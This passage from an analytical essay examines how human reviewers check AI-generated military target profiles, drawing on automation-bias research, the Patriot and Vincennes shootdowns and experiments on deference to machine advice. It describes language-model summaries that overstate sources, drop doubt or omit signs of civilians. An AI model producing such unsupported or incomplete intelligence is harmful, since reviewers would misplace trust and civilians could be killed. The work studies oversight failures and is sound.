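Suppose the force has done this properly and the precision is 90%. That is an average over many files, which can differ a lot. Say the system has flagged 30,000 people. For 20,000 of them, the evidence includes intercepted orders, and 99% of the flags are correct. For the other 10,000, the flags are based on contacts and changes of phone, and 72% are correct. The average is 90%, but a reviewer who opens one of the weaker files faces a 28% chance that the person is not a fighter.

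A better estimate for the subgroup also does not settle the individual case. One more fact, such as that the person works as a reporter, may reduce the probability that the flag is correct almost to zero, and the duty to verify requires the force to look for such facts if feasible. The average can help the force decide whether to use the system at all and how much checking each flag needs.

### Vehicles, people and written summaries

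Software that detects vehicles in images also compares new cases with labelled ones. The ICRC gives the example of a system that identifies a missile by how closely it matches objects labelled "missile" in the training data. A reviewer is much better placed to check this kind of output, because he or she can look at the same picture and often see the mistake. The label is also closer to the legal question, because an enemy army's tank is a military objective by its nature, whereas nothing visible about a man makes him a member of an armed group.

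The picture may not show that an object is a decoy or a wreck. A lorry is much harder to judge than a tank because its status depends on its load and who is using it. Viveros Álvarez imagines a system that treats all school buses as targets after enemy fighters have misused one. A reviewer who checked only whether each object was a school bus would approve them all.

The ICRC contrasts two outputs that a system might give. One classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while the other predicts with 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. An analyst can check the first output against the image. The second also contains claims about whose tank it is, what it is likely to do and which weapon is best. The image may show none of this, but the single percentage makes these claims look like one finding.

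Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read a pile of reports and write a summary, which might include information missing from a score, such as who uses a building and since when. According to an article published by Georgia Tech (2026), the American military has used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, with the Maven system to find and prioritise targets in operations in Iran and Venezuela. The article does not describe the prompts or the files.

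A wrong summary can read exactly like a right one. Language models generate text from patterns in their training data, and they sometimes produce statements that their sources don't support. Suppose an informant of unknown reliability reported that men "may have stored equipment" in a hall in March. A summary might state that the group uses the hall to store weapons. This drops the doubt, changes "equipment" to "weapons" and presents a report about March as current. A model might also treat two men who share a name as one person, or count three reports that repeat one rumour as three confirmations.

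A strange score or a box drawn around the wrong part of a photograph may put a reviewer on guard, but a fluent paragraph reads like the work of a competent colleague. Clear, specific prose is some evidence that a human writer knows the material, but it is much weaker evidence when a language model wrote it, because the model can write just as clearly about something that isn't in its sources. Viveros Álvarez warns that such inventions, usually called hallucinations, could lead a force to target civilians, but she doesn't estimate how often they occur in military use.

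Summaries can also leave things out, which is harder to notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool by the software company Palantir that can search large amounts of unsorted data for signs of civilians near a target. This could save lives, because nobody has time to read everything. But if the tool reports nothing, the analyst can't tell from the report alone whether the area has no civilians, the data have a gap or the software missed a sentence.

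### Uncertain human sources and linked evidence

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that intelligence work done by people is probabilistic too. Informants lie, analysts guess, and an officer also relies on a pattern when he concludes from a man's movements that the man is a fighter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article by the British think tank RUSI, criticises how Israel has used AI but accepts that machine learning could in theory combine intelligence into a more rigorous picture of a target.

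This objection shows that relying on probabilities does not make a target profile worthless. It is strongest if the force has measured the system's errors, found that it makes fewer than its analysts do, and used the score as a reason to look further. A tested classifier would then be a better source than many informants.

The comparison with human informants is a weaker defence of approving a bare score. An informant who claims to have seen a man carrying rockets has reported something relevant to the man's legal status, and a handler can ask when, where and from how far away. If the informant says only that the man is "one of them", the reviewer is no better off than with a score. Human errors also tend to differ from case to case, although a shared prejudice can produce the same mistake many times. A bad label in a classifier can affect thousands of files at once, and every reviewer may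 see the same plausible result.

Another objection is that the profile may contain more than a score. The Israeli military describes the kind of tool that critics call Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and, according to The Conversation, denies using AI to identify operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of how such a tool might work for buildings. In it, the military holds tagged reports on one militant, including satellite images, phone data and notes from informants' handlers. Several mention the same location, so the software suggests that an officer interested in the man might also be interested in the place.

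If a reviewer can open those reports, and they establish what the man does and who is in the building, the second premise is false for that profile. The software has found the relevant pages faster than a clerk could have, and it hardly matters that its workings are opaque.

The links help much less if they lead back to the phone records that produced the score, or if several reports repeat one original source. They may also lead to evidence about a different question. In the Opinio Juris example, the place that keeps appearing is probably the militant's family home. The reports would be good evidence that he lives there, but they wouldn't show whether he is there now or how many relatives are in the house.

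## Automation bias and the opposite error

A thin target profile does little harm if reviewers treat it as a reason to look further. The argument's third premise is that automation bias hinders this, because instead of seeking and weighing other information, reviewers rely on the machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a tax clerk as a target because software has labelled him a fighter. An error of omission is failing to notice or act because the machine gave no warning, as when software that searches for signs of civilians finds none near a building, so the analyst never opens the drone footage that shows children in the yard.

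### Bias, trust and obedience

Accepting a machine's output is often sensible. If a program correctly identifies tanks in 99 out of 100 images in tests, and the reviewer has no better source, the reviewer can justifiably rely on it, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A wrong approval therefore does not by itself prove automation bias. That judgment also depends on how reliable the output was and what else the reviewer could have checked.

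Several other failings would look much like automation bias in a log of approvals. One is complacency, or insufficient monitoring, as when an operator stops watching the dials because the alarm has always worked. A person with automation bias may look at the dials, see that they contradict the machine, and follow the machine anyway. Researchers disagree about how separate the two are. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably. It cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both to the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making.

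Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to evidence for what one already believes, with or without a machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of doctors who favor evidence for a diagnosis they have already presumed. An analyst who suspected Christo before opening his file might trust a score of seven and dismiss a score of two. Such people can rely too much on a system whose output supports their belief, as Romeo and Conti point out, and too little on one whose output could have corrected it.

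Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later estimate too close to an initial number. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* concerns software that might tell a teacher an essay is 87% AI-written. Even a teacher who knows that such software makes mistakes may start from 87 and adjust too little. A colleague's guess could have the same effect, though a percentage from a computer looks more precise.

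An officer who is following orders may approve a target without believing the software. If the commander wants fifty names by the evening, more reliable software or a course in statistics would do little to prevent such approvals.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Romeo and Conti describe a system's reliability as the main influence on trust, and note that a failure, particularly the first, can greatly reduce trust. An analyst who caught the software labelling a nurse as a fighter last week might reject the next ten names, even if the software is right about nine of them.

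Judging reviewers therefore requires measuring both how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 90 right and 10 wrong, and four reviewers go through the same files.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals approved (of 10) | Right proposals rejected (of 90) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 90 | 100% |
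| Rejects ten files at random | 9 on average | 9 on average | 10% |
| Investigates and rejects ten files | 2 | 2 | 10% |

A reviewer can score perfectly on one of the two measures without exercising any judgment, either by accepting every recommendation and so never rejecting right advice, or by refusing every recommendation and so never following wrong advice. The override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, can't replace the two measures, because it is 10% both for the reviewer who investigates and for the one whose choices are no better than chance.

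The two errors also have different consequences. If a force can investigate a man again tomorrow, it loses a day by wrongly rejecting his file, but it may kill him and his family by wrongly approving it. If a missile is heading for a ship, rejecting a correct warning may kill the crew.

People also make mistakes without machines, so researchers need a further comparison to tell how many of the errors the machine caused. They can give the same task to a group that gets no advice, or ask each person for an answer before showing the advice and see who changes it.

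### The first experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s with NASA's support. In 1999 they and Mark Burdick published their best-known experiment, which Aviation Today summarised in *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a much more detailed account of an experiment whose figures match.

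Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes. Each student steered with a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. The student also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red zone. Half of the students worked unaided. The others had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this second group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

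The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of these six instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, so an inflated opinion of its accuracy can't fully explain their over-reliance. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

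The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88, so students using it did hardly better than the aid alone. Based on Skitka's averages, they corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes and failed on about five of the 88 events where its advice was good.

Pressing buttons in a laboratory is very different from judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. The students had nothing at stake, and the joystick took up much of their attention. But their task was easier than a target reviewer's in one respect, because the evidence contradicting the machine was on the same screen and they knew that this evidence was always right. A reviewer who doubts a score usually has to look for contrary evidence, which may be unreliable.

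Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Before simulated flights, researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides a message on the cockpit display. During the flights, the display showed a false fire message, and virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine in response, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

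Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. She had 144 students fly the simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs, with both students responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who worked alone. Telling students they must check every instruction made no significant difference either, but teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission.

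That casts doubt on the idea that a mistake will be caught because many people handle a target. But the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve, so was not a dedicated checker. Someone whose only job was to look for reasons against a strike might do better.

### What makes people defer

Researchers offer several explanations for such errors. People look for ways to avoid the effort of checking. They may also work less hard when they share a task, and Skitka and her colleagues suspected that this happens even when they share it with a computer. Some people may regard the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not followed events closely might doubt his own grasp of the situation more than he doubts the machine.

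*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Trust in the system, confidence, experience with the task, workload, complexity and time constraints all affected how much people relied on the system. In a pooled analysis of health care studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Most of the research reviewed still found that decision support improved performance overall.

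Many specialists had believed that automation bias occurred only when people did several things at once. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, also found it in people who had a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Reviewing a target profile is somewhat similar, since the reviewer must infer from indirect signs what a person or building is. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, which leaves its usual size uncertain.

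Computer alerts can both reduce and increase errors in prescribing medicines. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support, which included false and missing alerts, increased them by 86.6%. If every prescription carried the same initial risk of error, such a system would prevent more errors than it caused until it was wrong about 40% of the time. A hospital might reasonably adopt it on those figures.

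### Why rare errors are harder to catch

More reliable software passes fewer errors to the reviewer, but can also make the reviewer worse at catching them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to notice errors when they are using a system that has generally been reliable, have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift.

If the software is right 90% of the time, an analyst who reviews 20 proposals a day sees about two wrong ones daily, and her checks regularly find errors. If it is right 99% of the time, she sees about one wrong proposal every five days. On most days, her checks then only confirm what the software proposed, and she gets less practice at recognising wrong proposals.

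Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the errors made by one targeting system but only 20% of those made by a more accurate one. In 1,000 proposed targets, the first system makes 100 errors and she misses 40. The second makes 10 and she misses eight. The more accurate system still leads to far fewer wrong strikes, but her review stops only two errors instead of 60.

Her new habits become dangerous if the software gets worse. Suppose wartime changes lower its accuracy to 80% and nobody notices. If she still catches only 20% of the errors, she will approve 160 of the 200 wrong proposals. These figures are invented, and a real analyst might notice so large a change. But a reviewer is most useful when the software has started to fail, and by then she may have lost the habit of checking.

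*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example from driving. Tesla's president tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. His job presumably gave him a better idea of the system's limits than most drivers have.

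### Experiments with newer AI

Most early research on automation bias used simple alarms and rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. By the same logic, a targeting screen that lets users approve a target with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would probably encourage approval.

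Explaining the output does not reliably solve the problem. Romeo and Conti find that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a particularly large effect found by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the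 figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience therefore helped, but the experts still got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap may come from right advice raising scores. The readers also knew they were in an experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong advice. Fluent, confident prose might cause more bias than a bare score, but *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible and not yet directly tested.

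Other studies suggest that laboratory experiments overstate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People who are paid by the task have good reason to rush. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such work.

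Target reviewers are usually trained and know that lives depend on their decisions, so online workers are a poor guide to how reviewers behave. But the radiologists were trained too, and predicting who will reoffend resembles inferring membership of an armed group from phone records in that the person deciding can't see the right answer and may not learn it later.

Algorithm aversion also complicates the third premise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared American military cadets with the general public on a military task, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Although the experiment measured errors of commission but not of omission, the result is hard to reconcile with a general human tendency to defer. The evidence better supports a narrower premise, that people often defer when the machine has a good record and its answer takes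 a lot of work to check. Studies of time pressure have had mixed results, so haste may not always increase deference.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues' account draws on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found a chain of human and machine failures, and judged the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software unsuited to the mission.

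Some of these failures had nothing to do with the operators' trust. The software misidentified friendly aircraft regardless of who was watching. If the displays were poor, even a sceptical operator may have had trouble noticing the mistake.

Doctrine and training also encouraged operators to accept what the system proposed. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, a reason that applies less well to friendly aircraft. Critics said the training drilled operators by rote when they needed practice in judgment. The Patriot's perceived success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators further reason to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

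In some of the incidents, however, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement. An operator made an error of commission by confirming an engagement against a misidentified aircraft, which a researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues attributes to automation bias. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on what other information the operators had and whether they had time to use it. An operator who accepts the system's answer because the Army trained him to is also, to some extent, following instructions.

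The procedure put a human in the loop, but the confirmation did not stop the attack. Reviewers of target profiles generally have more time than a Patriot crew, so the case is more useful as a warning about training and habit than as a measure of how often they will fail.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, a naval air-defence system with functions much like the Patriot's. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

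The crew were under extreme stress. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. These circumstances could lead a crew to expect an attack and interpret new information to fit, which would be confirmation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe people who did not seem to recognise the information, which fits this explanation well, though they don't establish what each sailor was thinking.

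Kahn and colleagues present the disaster as a case of bias against automation. The Navy gave sailors a larger role in identifying aircraft than the Army gave Patriot crews, and taught them that parts of the system could fail. But sailors would have shown algorithm aversion only if they knew that the system showed the aircraft climbing and decided not to believe it, not if they misread the display or never took it in.

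The role of training is also uncertain. As evidence of the Navy's approach, Kahn and colleagues quote a manual's instruction to crews that, if time was short and an aircraft did not return the correct identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Such a rule could push a frightened crew towards firing. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

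Automation bias does not explain why the Vincennes shot down the airliner, because the crew did not follow wrong advice from the machine. An officer might have prevented the shootdown by stopping to compare the crew's reports with the data on the screen, but more suspicion of Aegis would not have helped.

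## Experiments on target identification with machine advice

Most research on automation bias has studied pilots, doctors and students doing tasks quite unlike reviewing a target file. In a few experiments that come closer, people see a machine's advice and then choose a weapon or decide whether someone or something is an enemy. These experiments are the most direct test of whether reviewers would defer to the machine, although nearly all the participants were students or members of the public.

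### An early missile experiment

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that an operator could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose quickly which missile already in the air to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should suggest which missile to send.

In one experiment, 64 engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and received a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student solved one problem with the table alone and another with symbols that showed how well each of three candidate missiles fitted the new target. Half of the students also had intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

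The symbols made the students faster but not significantly more accurate. Students did worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain suspected automation bias and left recommendations out of the next prototype. Its software would find every missile that could reach the target and leave the choice to the operator.

This evidence is limited. Each student made only two decisions, and those given the wrong recommendation also had to consider an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made their task harder regardless of the advice. The students also didn't have to judge whether the target was legitimate.

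The design choice still matters for target review. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice in flight. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that an aid should present information rather than recommend actions, unless it is perfectly reliable. A list of reports that mention a man would be information, while a score that classes him as a member of the enemy army is much closer to a recommendation.

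### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants received useless advice, one in a laboratory with 135 people from a university and another online with 423. The researchers presented the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

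In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

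| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everybody kept their answer. Decisions about firing the missile changed about as often as the identifications did.

The 41.3% accuracy figure looks slightly too low. Holbrook and colleagues also report that people were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. If so, and if first answers were as good in these rounds as in the others, accuracy should not have fallen below about 45%. Accuracy clearly fell, but the exact size of the drop online may be in doubt.

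The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1% of their answers even when the machine that disagreed with them was a plain one that gave its verdict in a text box. People's own confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. People were also more reluctant to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they took the task seriously.

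Deferring to the robot was not obviously foolish, because someone who can't remember a symbol loses little by adopting the view of an adviser who might. The only clue that the robot was guessing was that it disagreed with participants half of the time. Participants who were sure that they got most answers right could have worked out from this that the robot was guessing, but those who thought they were guessing themselves could not, because any adviser, good or bad, will disagree with random guesses half of the time.

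The experiment therefore shows that unsure people readily defer to an untested machine. It doesn't show that they ignore contrary evidence, because they had no evidence to look at once the symbol disappeared. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so a stranger making random guesses might have been just as persuasive. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want tests on people with relevant expertise.

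However, the task does resemble reviewing a score based on phone records in one respect, because the person deciding can't see the right answer in either case.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine advice with human advice in a much larger experiment, which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan, France and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

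Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback on their answers.

Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants now had 10 seconds to answer in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, and the features were partly or completely covered. The results can't isolate the effect of the shorter time limit, because it wasn't the only thing that made a round harder and the harder rounds always came last.

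In most rounds, after giving a first answer, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In the other rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

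People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often after advice from the human when the adviser was described as having finished training, but more often after advice from the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. These differences were small, and describing the AI as fully tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

Skill at the task made more of a difference. People who got every practice round right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

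Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI. They combined a short quiz with questions on familiarity and experience into an index. The predicted chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with a little background and 16% for people at the top. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, a little knowledge makes them overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

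The explanation is plausible, but this curve is weak evidence for it, because changing an answer is not in itself a mistake. A person who used the advice perfectly would accept every right correction and refuse every wrong one, and so would change answers fairly often. There were also few experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

A smaller analysis in the appendix, covering people who had done poorly in practice, is more useful because it separates good changes from bad ones. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the changes corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% were corrections. Knowledge of AI may have helped them judge the advice, or they may simply have paid more attention to the aircraft.

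### The same test at West Point

Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, they tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

Their main comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

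| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Test rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Coded as not following right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted rate in wrong-advice rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are about twice the 9.0% and 3.9% rates because they include only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The AI was right in about half of the 1,592 civilian rounds. Dividing the 143 cases of following wrong advice by the remaining 796 or so rounds gives 18%. For the cadets, 20 cases in about 258 rounds is just under 8%.

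The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and beliefs about and background in AI, but this hardly changed the result. The higher figures are the relevant measure of how often a person fails to stop a machine's mistake.

### Rounds in which the advice agreed

The figure of about 45% for correct advice has a more serious problem. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. That makes sense if the advice contradicted the first answer, and the paper describes selecting such rounds for its test of automation bias. But the totals suggest that the count also included rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer.

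The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice, whether the AI agreed or not. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592. Both totals should have been far smaller if the researchers had excluded the rounds in which the AI agreed.

It seems that a cadet who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it was coded as averse to algorithms. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the researchers coded 229 of these, or 89%, as failures to follow it. With only two possible answers, correct advice contradicts people only when they are wrong. For all 229 to be real rejections of the advice, the cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer in at least 229 of those 258 rounds, although they had got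 77% right in practice.

If the coding worked that way, the 45% does not measure how often people rejected right advice. In that case, the finding that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice is not evidence against a tendency to defer. A recount that excluded the rounds of agreement might still support that finding, but the published totals do not.

The same problem makes participants look better at resisting wrong advice than they were. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was also wrong, the two answers matched and there was no change to record. Wrong advice could therefore change the answers only of participants who had started with the right one.

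If first answers were as accurate as during practice, the AI wrongly contradicted civilians in about 414 rounds, and they switched to its answer in 143 of these, or about a third. Cadets switched in 20 of about 199, or a tenth. On the same assumption, cadets rejected roughly half of the AI's correct advice when their own first answer was wrong, but this estimate rests on only about 60 rounds and could easily be far off. All these estimates are rough because the practice pictures were clearer and the practice was untimed.

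The cadets' advantage grows after the correction. But the civilians no longer look especially resistant to bad advice, even though they could have checked it against the picture.

### Why the cadets may have done better

During practice, the civilians scored 52% on a choice between two answers, barely better than guessing, even with clear pictures, immediate feedback and no time limit. Perhaps many of them didn't understand the task or were clicking through the online survey without paying attention. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The cadets understood the task much better, and this alone could explain some of their resistance to wrong advice.

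The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds measure ability only roughly, and they don't show how carefully someone worked later.

The groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a tiny amount of course credit.

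The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers reply that identifying the aircraft required no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing for university-educated people under 26, many of whom have probably used AI a great deal since 2022.

Training is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it. The cadets scored higher on AI background, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction.

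Trusting an adviser because it is described as "extensively tested" is sensible if the description is true. In this experiment the description was only a label, and that adviser was wrong as often as the other. A reviewer who trusts a system because the force says it has tested it likewise depends on the quality of the tests. If the force checked the software against its own faulty labels, a well-trained reviewer could be confidently misled.

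The adjusted analysis also gives reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Neither AI background nor beliefs about AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being at West Point did. The cause could be military education, the way the academy selects its students, or greater effort, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which. In their earlier work on pilots, Kahn and colleagues concluded that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users.

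Horowitz and Kahn had defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The cadets' results give reason to doubt that, so the civilian error rates are a poor estimate for officers. The cadets' rates may also be a poor estimate for an analyst with ten years' experience, who could be better at the work or more set in a routine.

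### What military participants say about AI advice

Other researchers have asked military participants about their attitudes to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that some military groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how forces should use and oversee it.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

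These answers are some evidence against the idea that people regard a computer as an authority. But people's accounts of how they rely on a machine can differ from their behavior, as they did for the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message.

Scepticism about a machine's moral judgement may also do little to prevent automation bias when the output looks like a fact. Another participant in the field study called the system "useful for intel", though not for advice. Reviewers receive a target profile as intelligence, so someone who would never let software decide whether a man deserves to die might still accept its claim that he belongs to a mortar crew.

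### From the experiments to a target reviewer

The two main experiments resemble different kinds of target review. Checking an aircraft against a guide is like checking whether software has correctly labelled a tank, because in both cases the evidence is in the picture. A reviewer given a score based on a man's calls and movements is more like Holbrook's participants.

People deferred to the adviser in about two-thirds of disagreements in the online drone task and, on the rough estimate above, in about a third of those in the comparable civilian rounds with aircraft. The participants and advisers differed too much between the two tasks to attribute the gap to the visible evidence alone, but we would expect such a gap if people defer more when they can't check the advice.

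Neither experiment let people look for more evidence, as a real reviewer should when in doubt. Participants could not ask for another image, open a source report or call a colleague. The experiments tested only whether people changed their minds using the information they already had, so they provide almost no evidence about errors of omission.

Real reviewers could do better than the participants, since they usually have more than ten seconds, more training and other people to consult. They could also do worse, because the advice in these experiments was right only half of the time and participants had never seen it succeed. A reviewer has more reason to trust software that was right in most of last month's cases, which makes its next mistake easier to miss. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer who opens a target profile often sees the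 machine's conclusion first and may never form an independent view.

The comparison with human advisers also complicates the third premise. The cadets changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, and in the full survey a well-trained human was slightly more persuasive than a well-tested machine. If this holds for real reviewers, an unsure officer might approve a colleague's weak target file almost as readily as one from software. Replacing the software with a human analyst would then make the review little more independent, unless the analyst also supplied evidence the officer could check.

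## Time pressure and the number of targets

The argument's fourth premise is that reviewers don't have time to look for the facts a profile leaves out. "Time pressure" can mean a short deadline for one decision, a long queue of files, or a command that wants more targets. These pressures have different causes and remedies, and a force can face one without the others.

### Deadlines, queues and demands for more

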